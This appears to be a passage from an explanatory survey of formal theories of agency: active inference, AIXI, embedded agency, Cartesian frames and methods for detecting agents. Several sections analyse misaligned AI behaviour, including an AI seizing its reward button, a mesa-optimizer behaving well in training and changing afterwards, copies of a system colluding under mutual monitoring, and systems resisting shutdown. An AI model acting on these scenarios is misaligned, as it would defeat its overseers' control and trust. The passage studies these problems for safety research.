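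The predictor's goals are also a probability distribution, $g$, over the observations it would like to receive. It chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t).$$

The first sum measures how surprising the expected observations are relative to the goal. In Levine's example, the goal is a body temperature of 37°C, so being cold counts as a surprise, and the agent dresses warmly to avoid it. The second sum measures how much information the agent expects each observation to provide about the hidden state.

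Minimising the first sum alone is the same as maximising the expected value of $\sum_t \log g(x_t)$, so only the information term adds anything to utility maximisation. Looking at the sky was worth 1.3 to the walker with the umbrella, but only because clouds could change the decision. If the walker had to take the umbrella anyway, looking would be worth nothing to a utility maximiser. An active predictor would still value it at about 0.27, the information that clouds carry about rain (in natural-logarithm units). Levine describes valuing information in this way as a substitute that takes less computation than planning far enough ahead to discover what the information is good for. The agent may also spend effort learning things that serve none of its goals.

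A well-known objection is that an agent that minimises surprise should go and sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens. It would do so if it measured surprise by its own predictions. But suppose its goal distribution gives a probability of 0.9 to seeing food and 0.1 to seeing darkness. It can sit in a dark room or go to the kitchen, where it has a 70% chance of seeing food and otherwise sees darkness:

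| | Dark room | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise by its own predictions | 0 | 0.61 |
| Average surprise by its goal | 2.30 | 0.76 |

Given the agent's goal, the kitchen is much less surprising than the dark room. The information term also counts against the dark room, because the agent would learn little in a place where nothing happens. This answers the objection, but as with the utility function, an observer can't predict what the agent will do without knowing its goal.

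### Probabilities for mathematics

Savage's gambler still needs some probability for the digit of π. Logical induction, which Levine also describes, is a standard for such probabilities. Each day, as a slow process proves more theorems, the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for every arithmetical statement, as if it were a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The agent meets the standard if no trader with a fast (polynomial-time) strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits at these prices. If the agent kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.3 and only a tenth of the digits were sevens, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling. The price should therefore settle near 0.1, unless a fast strategy can spot a pattern in the digits. An agent could use such prices to estimate how likely another program is to cooperate before finding a proof, which FairBot can't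 do. But the standard concerns the long run, so the prices on any given day may be poor estimates.

### Are limited agents safer?

Many arguments about dangerous AI involve an agent that pursues a single goal in every situation. A limited agent might instead follow a set of rules of thumb that don't add up to any one goal, and the measured inconsistencies of current AI systems fit this description. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility theory is only weakly informative about how AI will behave. They also argue that, instead of globally coherent agents, developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally.

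Ortega's formula quantifies this hope. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the agent can't take any action more than $e^{\beta}$ times as often as its default policy does. Suppose the default policy takes some disastrous action once in a million choices. With $\beta = 2$, the agent takes it at most 7.4 times in a million, even if the disaster has the highest utility. With $\beta = 20$, the limit is 485 million times the default rate, which is above 100% and so gives no protection. Limited computation therefore makes an agent safer if its default policy is safe and it can't search far beyond that policy, but the second condition no longer holds once the agent has enough computing power.

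However, a dangerous agent only has to plan better than the people trying to stop it, not perfectly. No chess program plays perfectly, yet the best ones beat every human. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so despite having limited computation. Levine reports how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it, before AI systems fail about half the time. For software tasks, this rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026.

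Satisficing doesn't make an agent safe either, because Simon's rule accepts any plan that reaches the aspiration level, including one that involves breaking into a website. Changing the formalism may not help. In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) suggests, rather speculatively, that active inference also accounts for self-preservation and acquiring resources. The case for rules of thumb gives us good reason to doubt detailed predictions from utility theory, but much less reason to expect capable systems to be harmless.

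### When has a limited agent settled down?

Tests of an AI system are a poor guide to its later behaviour if it is still changing. Researchers usually consider a learning agent to have converged when its behaviour or performance in each state of the environment stops changing, but neither the agent nor its designers can normally see that state. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines convergence in terms of the agent's own states. Its bounded agent has a finite number of internal states, each of which includes the agent's memory, weights and everything else about it. One rule updates the state after every action and observation, and another selects actions based on the state.

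Under their first definition, an agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states needed to reproduce everything it might do from then on can't fall any further. An agent that is learning which of several slot machines pays best may need many states to keep track of its results. If it ends up playing the same machine forever, one state is enough.

The second definition is based on how much the agent's expected future performance differs between occasions when it is in exactly the same internal state. The agent's performance has converged when the largest such difference stops shrinking. The difference needn't reach zero, because an agent with too few states may go on treating a good situation and a bad one as the same.

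Abel and colleagues prove that both quantities always approach a limit, but behaviour may settle before performance or after it. A developer who finds that performance has settled in this sense therefore can't conclude that behaviour has. Both quantities also depend on the environment, so an agent that settles down during testing may start changing again after its release. Researchers still need to develop efficient methods for estimating either quantity on an actual agent.

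## What changes when the agent is part of the world it acts on?

The models so far separate the agent from its environment and let the two interact only through observations and actions. But a real AI system runs on computers that take up space and use electricity, and anyone with access to them can copy the system, alter it or switch it off. Its reasoning is also a physical process in the world it reasons about.

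### AIXI

The purest model of an agent outside its world is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. At step $k$, with $m$ as the last step, it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

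The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each $q$ is a program that simulates one possible environment. Given the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$, a universal computer $U$ runs the program and outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$. Programs that contradict what AIXI has already seen drop out.
- The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ depends on the program's length $\ell(q)$ in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count for more.
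- The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the last step.
- The alternating sums and maxima do the planning. They average over everything that might happen after each action, assuming that AIXI will go on to choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose that one step remains and only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight. It predicts a reward of 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right, while the longer one predicts 0 for the left and 10 for the right. The left lever's expected reward is $8/9 \approx 0.89$ and the right lever's is $10/9 \approx 1.11$, so AIXI pulls the right one. In reality, infinitely many programs always remain, and no computer can carry out the calculation.

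### A player outside the game

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy, a robot in the real world, has none of these advantages. She has no clear boundary between herself and everything else, she is much smaller than the world she has to understand, and she is made of parts that she or something else could change.

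AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input. The actions always come from outside the program, so none of the programs contains AIXI, and AIXI has no hypothesis in which a damaged chip changes how it thinks. A well-known worry is that a robot built this way would drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. It could consider that its actions might stop having any effect after the anvil lands, but only as an arbitrary rule about its environment. Knowing how computers work would not lead it to expect this.

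Engineers could partly fix this by tampering with the robot's circuits in small, reversible ways. A modified AIXI that works out what it would have chosen, and compares this with what its body did, could learn that physical interference changes its actions. It would then have good reason to expect an anvil to interfere permanently. Even so, we can't clearly tell from the purest model of a rational agent whether a machine would protect its own hardware, which is one of the things safety researchers most want to know.

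Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping problems, which they call decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

### Taking the five

In decision theory, an agent chooses by comparing what would happen under each action. But an agent that knows its own program may be able to work out which action it will take, and then it has to reason about actions it knows it won't take. If the probability of taking action $A$ is zero, the probability of any result given $A$ is $0/0$, which is undefined.

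The five-and-ten problem shows how badly this can go wrong. An agent that cares only about money can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. It knows its own code and the rules of the situation. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". It takes the 5 if it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, and otherwise it takes the 10.

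An agent that searches for long enough takes the 5, even though this looks foolproof. The failure involves the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose a proof of this statement exists.
2. The agent finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5.
3. It gets \$5, so the first half of the statement is true. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic any "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the 10.
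4. The agent can prove all of this from its own code. It can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, then it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, which also let two FairBots cooperate, the statement is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent turns down the 10 because it has proved that the 10 is worth nothing, and the proof works only because the agent turns down the 10. More thinking doesn't help, since every step of the proof is correct.

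This agent may seem rigged, because it takes the \$10 only when it finds no proof. An agent that looks for the shortest proof about both bills and takes the better one does get the \$10 here. But Demski and Garrabrant note that misleading proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the situation becomes harder to predict, so the error could return in a more complicated version of the same choice.

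Real machines are never quite certain what they will do, but that slight uncertainty may not be enough for them to evaluate their options correctly. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. When it considers turning right, it infers that it would be damaged, so it keeps turning left even if turning right would be better.

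Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then gives it real evidence, but that evidence can mislead. Someone applying for a job as a security guard might find that a single unpredictable theft goes unpunished. Being the kind of person who steals has very different consequences from that one theft if the interviewer is an excellent judge of character.

In another of their examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that it is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she shows a low card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can tell when she has a high one, and she loses \$1 each time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she loses only 25 cents. So she does better to follow the plan she would have committed to before drawing, which is never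 to show a card. An agent smaller than its world can't follow such plans in general, because it can't foresee every situation it might meet.

### A world too big to model

AIXI's mathematical guarantees assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. An embedded agent does not meet this assumption, because a complete model of its world would have to describe the whole agent, including the model itself.

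When none of an agent's hypotheses is true, Bayes's rule can keep it switching between them. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by $7/3$, and each tail divides them by the same amount. With ten more heads than tails, the agent is almost 4,800 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. Eventually there will be ten more tails than heads, and it will be just as sure of the second. It goes back and forth forever. Neth worried that a machine could become so confident that it stops deferring to people, and this agent repeatedly becomes that confident in a false hypothesis.

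A better model of the world can also make a machine's goal ambiguous. A designer might define the goal in terms of people and houses, and the machine might later adopt a model of physics that contains only particles. It would then have to translate the goal into new terms, and there may be several ways to do so. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a mapmaker who must predict the route of an unfinished road, when the builders will read the map and build the road somewhere else. The same problem can arise whenever a prediction affects the thing it predicts.

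### Handing work to something more capable

An embedded agent can build tools, train successors or rewrite itself. People who build AI systems are in the same position, since they want something more capable than themselves to pursue their goals. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem robust delegation, and they also consider it from the machine's side. A very capable machine helping people might be like an adult trying to serve the wishes of a toddler, who is confused about what it wants and will agree to almost anything if asked in the right way.

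Much of the difficulty comes from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone tries hard to maximise it. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens:

- The measure contains noise. The tallest basketball players are usually not the best ones.
- Extreme cases follow different rules. A measure that works well on ordinary plans may fail on plans that score extraordinarily high.
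- The measure doesn't cause the goal. Carrying an umbrella won't make it rain.
- Another agent manipulates the measure.

Careful statistics can correct for the noise, at least in simple cases. Suppose a plan's true value is usually within 3 points of zero, and its measured score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. One plan scores 11.2 and another −7.5. The first almost certainly has a true value of 1.2 and the second 2.5, so the plan with the much lower score is better. But this correction requires knowing how the errors arise, and an agent without an accurate model of the world may not know that.

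For extreme cases, one proposal is to optimise less. A quantilizer draws plans at random from a source that people trust and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction $f$. If the average error in the trusted source is at most $c$, the expected error of the chosen plan is at most $c/f$. With $f = 1\%$, a disastrous plan that comes up once in a million draws has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen. This is similar to the limit on how far Ortega's agent can move from its default policy, and it has a similar weakness. Lowering $f$ seems to improve results only up to a point, and the improvement may stop suddenly. A quantilizer would also have no special reason to build successors that are quantilizers.

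AIXI illustrates the danger of manipulation. If its programmers reward it by pressing a button, it earns more by taking control of the button than by doing what they want. Designers can avoid this by having the agent judge its plans with its current utility function, which assigns no value to seizing the button. However, if that function refers to what people want, the agent may still have a reason to change what they want. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want only the drug, so that they become very easy to satisfy.

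### Agents made of parts

The last of their problems is that an agent's own parts may work against it. An agent that builds houses might create a smaller agent to build the stairs. If the smaller agent's only goal is better stairs, it may ruin the house to get them.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Training searches through a huge number of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some goal. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its goal needs to match the designer's only in the cases that training covered, as with the agent that collected keys. A capable mesa-optimizer might recognise that it is in training, behave well so that it is selected, and change its behaviour afterwards.

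Demski and Garrabrant simplify the question of how much testing would rule this out to a program that should only ever print 1, and for which printing 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs of length $L$ print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be sure by watching that an unknown program of that length will never print 0, one has to wait longer than the slowest of these takes to print it, and that time grows faster than any computable function of $L$. This is a worst case, and anyone who can read the program may find the answer at once. But neural networks are hard to read, so developers rely heavily on watching what they do.

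Demski and Garrabrant argue that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, and that building powerful systems with confused concepts puts them in a bad position. They don't predict that future machines will fail by taking \$5 bills, so the link to safety is indirect. It is closest for delegation and for parts of an agent that have their own goals, where trained systems already show milder versions of the problem.

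### When the world contains another AIXI

Even an agent that never reasons about itself may be unable to predict another agent like itself. AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate. No program can simulate AIXI, so none can simulate an environment that contains a second AIXI. When two AIXI agents interact, neither agent's hypotheses include its true environment, so neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

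When two agents model each other, adding a missing hypothesis to one agent's list can leave the other's incomplete. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents that each plan against a list of policies the other might have. If the second agent's actual policy isn't on the first agent's list, one can add it. But the first agent then plans differently, so its new policy may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding that policy changes the second agent, and so on. Avoiding this requires a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason with it.

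One such set uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. A program could query the oracle about whether the program will print 1 more than half the time, then do the opposite of the answer. Either fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, and the program prints 1 exactly half the time. Agents that use such an oracle can consider worlds containing other agents that use it.

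*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a more direct repair. Its joint AIXI agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. The agent applies the preference for simple programs to a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, where each percept is an observation plus a reward. Researchers had widely assumed that this approach would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

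It can fail even in about the simplest environment. The agent picks 0 or 1, receives that number as its reward, and observes nothing else. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls to zero. Under ordinary AIXI's model, that probability never falls below a fixed positive level, whatever the actions are.

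They also prove that the model learns any computable environment that involves no chance and never stops producing percepts, provided its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, they fall slightly short of 1 because some programs stop producing output. The probability the rescaled model gives to the correct next percept approaches 1, even if an adversary picks the actions. It is not known whether something similar holds for environments with chance.

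The negative result is less damaging than it sounds, because it requires a sequence of actions that no program can generate, and joint AIXI might never choose one. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether their agent would behave well in reasonable environments. They prefer the version with reflective oracles, because a program could approximate it more closely given more time. That version still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about a machine that improves itself.

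### An agent that predicts itself

Meulemans and colleagues develop the idea of predicting one's own actions into a full theory. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", rules that generate both what the agent does and what happens to it. The agent revises its beliefs after each action as well as each percept, and it plans as an evidential reasoner does.

In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, a player who cooperates loses one point and the other player gains two. Suppose the agent assigns probability $w$ to a universe in which both players always make the same move, and the rest to one in which they move independently. In both universes, each player cooperates half the time. If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability $(1+w)/2$, so cooperating earns the agent $w$ points on average. Defecting earns it $1-w$. At $w = 0.8$, the agent cooperates because it expects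 0.8 points instead of 0.2, while a causal reasoner with the same beliefs would defect.

An agent that prefers simple universes will tend to expect this kind of similarity, because describing two copies of a program takes hardly more space than describing one, while two unrelated programs need two descriptions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent always starts out treating its own policy as some evidence about its environment, including any other agents there. They also construct a set of universes that includes agents using the same prediction method, which solves the problem of the ever-growing lists. This adds to the concern about using copies of an AI system to monitor each other.

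The theory avoids dividing by zero by requiring that the agent never rule out any action. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. But this doesn't remove the worry about the cosmic ray. Suppose an agent choosing between the \$5 and \$10 bills is 99.9% sure that it works properly and always takes the 5. It gives the remaining 0.1% to a universe in which faulty circuits make it pick a bill at random and then drop it three times out of four. Taking the 10 would prove that it is faulty, and so is worth only \$2.50 on average, while taking the 5 is worth almost \$5. The agent therefore takes the 5, and the result confirms its beliefs. It predicts what will happen very accurately. It is wrong only about what would have happened if it had taken the 10, and it never gets any evidence about that. A richer set of universes might prevent this mistake, but accurate self-prediction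 doesn't guarantee good choices.

### Choices without a fixed border

Another approach drops the assumption that the world comes already divided into an agent and an environment. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat each division as one of many possible ways of describing the same set of worlds. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function

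$$\cdot : A \times E \to W$$

that gives the world in $W$ resulting from each combination. One can draw it as a table. This is the frame for someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella, an example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

The table describes what the agent could do, not what it will do, and it has no utilities. An agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another row makes it false in every column. This agent controls whether it carries an umbrella but not whether it rains.

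If the agent can look at the sky first, the table gains two rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny". The agent then also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. Observing a fact means being able to choose differently depending on whether that fact is true. An agent therefore can't observe what it controls, because it could then choose to carry an umbrella exactly when it isn't carrying one, which is a contradiction.

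Another column could represent a meteor destroying the Earth before the agent is born, so that both rows lead to the same dead world in that column. The agent then no longer controls anything, because its choice alone doesn't determine whether it carries an umbrella. It can ensure only that, if there is no meteor, it carries an umbrella. A frame can therefore include worlds in which the agent never exists, which is hard to express in a model where observations and actions alternate.

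Garrabrant and colleagues also use frames to combine and divide agents. A corporation is an agent, and its sales department is a subagent with its own options. A person who has made a promise is a subagent of the person they were before, with fewer options. This lets researchers ask precise questions about parts with their own goals, such as how much a group's success depends on every member sharing its aims.

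However, the theory assumes that the agent can choose freely. Its frame for the five-and-ten problem is a table with two rows, one of which is obviously better. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a person who describes a decision from the outside has already solved most of the problem by separating the agent from the rest of the world. The agent still has to draw that boundary itself, and observers can disagree about where it belongs.

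### Is the outside view good enough?

AIXI leaves out a great deal but can still be useful. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use it as an upper bound on machine intelligence. They suggest thinking about superintelligence both by extending current trends and by working down from this theoretical limit. They measure intelligence as the average reward an agent earns across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. No agent can have a higher average than AIXI, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build an engine. They also see training a large model to predict text as a rough approximation of AIXI's method of prediction, one that improves with scale.

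Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory can be helpful even if nobody can run it. They object that embedded agents have to solve different problems from AIXI's, so approximating AIXI's solution isn't enough. The best reply is that agents may not need to solve these problems in practice. People believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies, and mostly got along fine. Pain kept them from damaging themselves, and engineers could similarly give a robot a penalty for damage. So an agent can function with a mistaken picture of itself, but we can't predict from this which mistakes a powerful machine would make.

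The upper bound also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because the language determines how long each program is and therefore which environments count as simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Suppose that doing nothing earns 0.1 per step, and that in the chosen language the short programs say that doing anything else brings zero reward forever. If AIXI is 99% sure of this, and otherwise expects acting to earn 1 per step, then acting is worth only 0.01 per step. AIXI therefore does nothing and never finds out that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure of intelligence is entirely subjective. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice and suggest that training on a lot of relevant data could remedy this.

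AIXI is still the best available model of the limit on how well a machine could learn and plan through a fixed channel, provided one also states the language. It fits a chatbot that only exchanges text with a user quite well. It fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face less well, because they were programs acting on computers, and such agents may be able to reach the machines that run them or meet copies of themselves. Genewein and colleagues themselves count it as a shortcoming that AIXI cannot consider itself, or another AIXI, part of its environment, and they point to the work of Meulemans and colleagues as a way forward.

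## How can an agent be told apart from other systems?

AIXI's formula assumes that someone has already picked out the agent and the channel that connects it to the world. A person studying a trained neural network, or a few hundred programs working together, has to identify both first. Russell and Norvig advised treating something as an agent if its behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory on a similar idea, and several formal definitions of an agent start from his theory.

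### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the design stance relies on what its makers built it to do, and expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. Roughly, Dennett counts a system as an agent if the intentional stance is a useful way to understand it.

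*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. One could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but that description, unlike Newton's laws, would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "if the room is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the room close to the chosen temperature". The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This part is a neural network that picks moves by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

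An observer with enough computing power could predict all the network's moves from those numbers without attributing a goal to it. So whether the intentional stance is useful depends partly on the observer.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. The observer makes one list of goals that the system might be pursuing and another list of devices, which are rules that link inputs directly to outputs. $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the goals, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over the devices. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes's rule gives

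$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Langosco and colleagues used this comparison to separate a system that pursues the wrong goal from one that is merely incompetent.

In the original experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons, and the observer allows for mistakes at some unknown rate. A device chooses each move using only its last move and what is in the square ahead.

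Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right through empty squares, with the red balloon ahead of it and the other three behind. An agent that wants the red balloon and makes mistakes at rate $\varepsilon$ would do this with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{10}$, which averages $1/11$ over all possible rates. The red balloon is one of four goals, so $M_g$ is about $1/44 \approx 0.023$. If the triangle is a device instead, it has faced the same situation ten times and made the same move each time. The probability of this, averaged over all the probabilities the device might give to its four moves, is $3! \times 10!/13! \approx 0.0035$. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%.

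The table shows the results for four of the paths that Orseau and colleagues tried:

| Path | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that a simple rule would be unlikely to get there. A weakness of the method is that its formula compares only two explanations, even if both are bad. For the random path, giving each move a probability of one quarter would predict the moves better than either the goals or the devices do.

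The result also depends on what is on the lists. In the ten-step example, a ball rolling to the right would also get an 87% probability of being an agent. If the observer gives half of the device list's weight to the rule "keep going straight", that probability falls to about 4%. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call their definition relative.

### Systems that recover, and states that act as beliefs

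Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points, called the basin of attraction, to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to the whole system, so it doesn't require first separating an agent from its surroundings. One example is a building crew shut in with its materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it the next day. Another is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still gets the right answer. A satellite is not an optimising system in this sense, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

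A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also an optimising system. Flint compares it with a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot makes the system more robust, because it can lift the ball over a barrier. It also makes the system easier to redirect, since a tiny change to the robot's memory could send the ball somewhere else, while no tiny change to the valley could. Robustness matters a lot for safety, because an attempt to switch a system off is a disturbance that a robust system could withstand. But the definition of an optimising system includes balls and trees, and it doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent.

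Another approach is to look for beliefs inside the machine. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use the partially observable Markov decision process, the textbook model of an agent that can't see the state of the world. They consider a machine with internal states $m$, which change when it receives an input. An interpretation $\psi$ assigns each internal state a belief about an imagined world, along with a model of how that world works and what it rewards. The machine counts as an agent under this interpretation if it meets two conditions. Whenever an input changes the internal state, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes's rule gives. The machine's action $\omega(m)$ must also be the best one for its belief:

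$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

In one example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the world is in the first of two conditions. When this number is 0.5, the machine takes the second of its two actions. According to the model, the world will then be in the first condition with probability 0.45. The machine will receive input 1 with probability 0.9 if the world is in the first condition and 0.4 if it is in the second. After input 1, the correct belief is

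$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.9}{0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.4} = 0.648,$$

and the machine's internal state does change from 0.5 to 0.648.

The beliefs have to be consistent but not true, so a badly mistaken machine can still be an agent. However, the definition requires exact Bayesian updating, which real machines can't do in complicated worlds. It also includes trivial cases, such as a machine that always produces the same output, which qualifies if the interpreter imagines a world with only one state and a reward for that output. Shah similarly observes that a twitching robot maximises the utility of twitching.

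### Changing the world to find the agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does not fit, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. An observer who only watches what the rock does could still conclude that it is trying to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues use this example to criticise the comparison of goals and devices, and argue that the observer should ask what would happen if things were different.

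They make this precise with causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each of which depends on its direct causes and on chance. Its graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention changes one variable from outside and leaves the rules for the others unchanged. This is different from observing the variable. Seeing people carry umbrellas is evidence of rain, but making them carry umbrellas doesn't affect the weather.

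A causal influence diagram marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities. Safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence, but they often assume which variables are the decisions. Kenton and colleagues want to identify the decision variables by experiment.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips in the opposite direction with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. Finding the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse. If it chooses right, it can find the cheese by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

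$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

Choosing left is worth only 0.30. The experimenters can now change how often the mouse slips, where the cheese usually is, or both:

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of choosing right | Value of choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
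| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Moving the cheese reverses the best choice, and so does making the floor much more slippery. Doing both makes right the best choice again.

To represent these changes, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that determines the original variable's value. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for its reward is the usual location of the cheese, and the mechanism for its choice is its decision rule. Researchers who use causal models commonly assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for the physical law that links altitude to temperature. It fails for the mouse because moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, and an agent can be identified by this kind of dependence.

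The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If the experimenters move the cheese only once, after the mouse has learned its usual place, the mouse will go the wrong way even if it is an agent. They have to move the cheese in every trial and give the mouse time to learn.

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about its position only because of the cheese. The experimenters can confirm this by handing out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, since the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice. They should also check that the mouse stops responding to the location of the cheese if its choice no longer affects where it goes.

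The full procedure has three steps:

1. Change one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and record which mechanisms respond.
2. Cut the links between variables, as in the test with free cheese, to separate ends from means.
3. Mark the ends as utilities and the variables that adapt for their sake as decisions. Decisions and utilities that are connected in this way belong to the same agent.

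Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which real machines often can't do. Another is that the experimenters can replace any mechanism with any fixed rule, which is much easier in a simulation than in the real world. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

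The method can expose mistakes in a safety analysis. A system that recommends content to get clicks might push users towards extreme views, because this makes their clicks easier to predict. Some researchers proposed rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. In the usual diagram, the system then has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if the developers build the model from data on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the data, and therefore the model, the reward and the system's policy. The policy therefore adapts to how recommendations influence people, but the diagram shows this only if it includes the mechanisms.

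### Thermostats and frozen networks

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold, making the room even colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But engineers who knew about the rewiring would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

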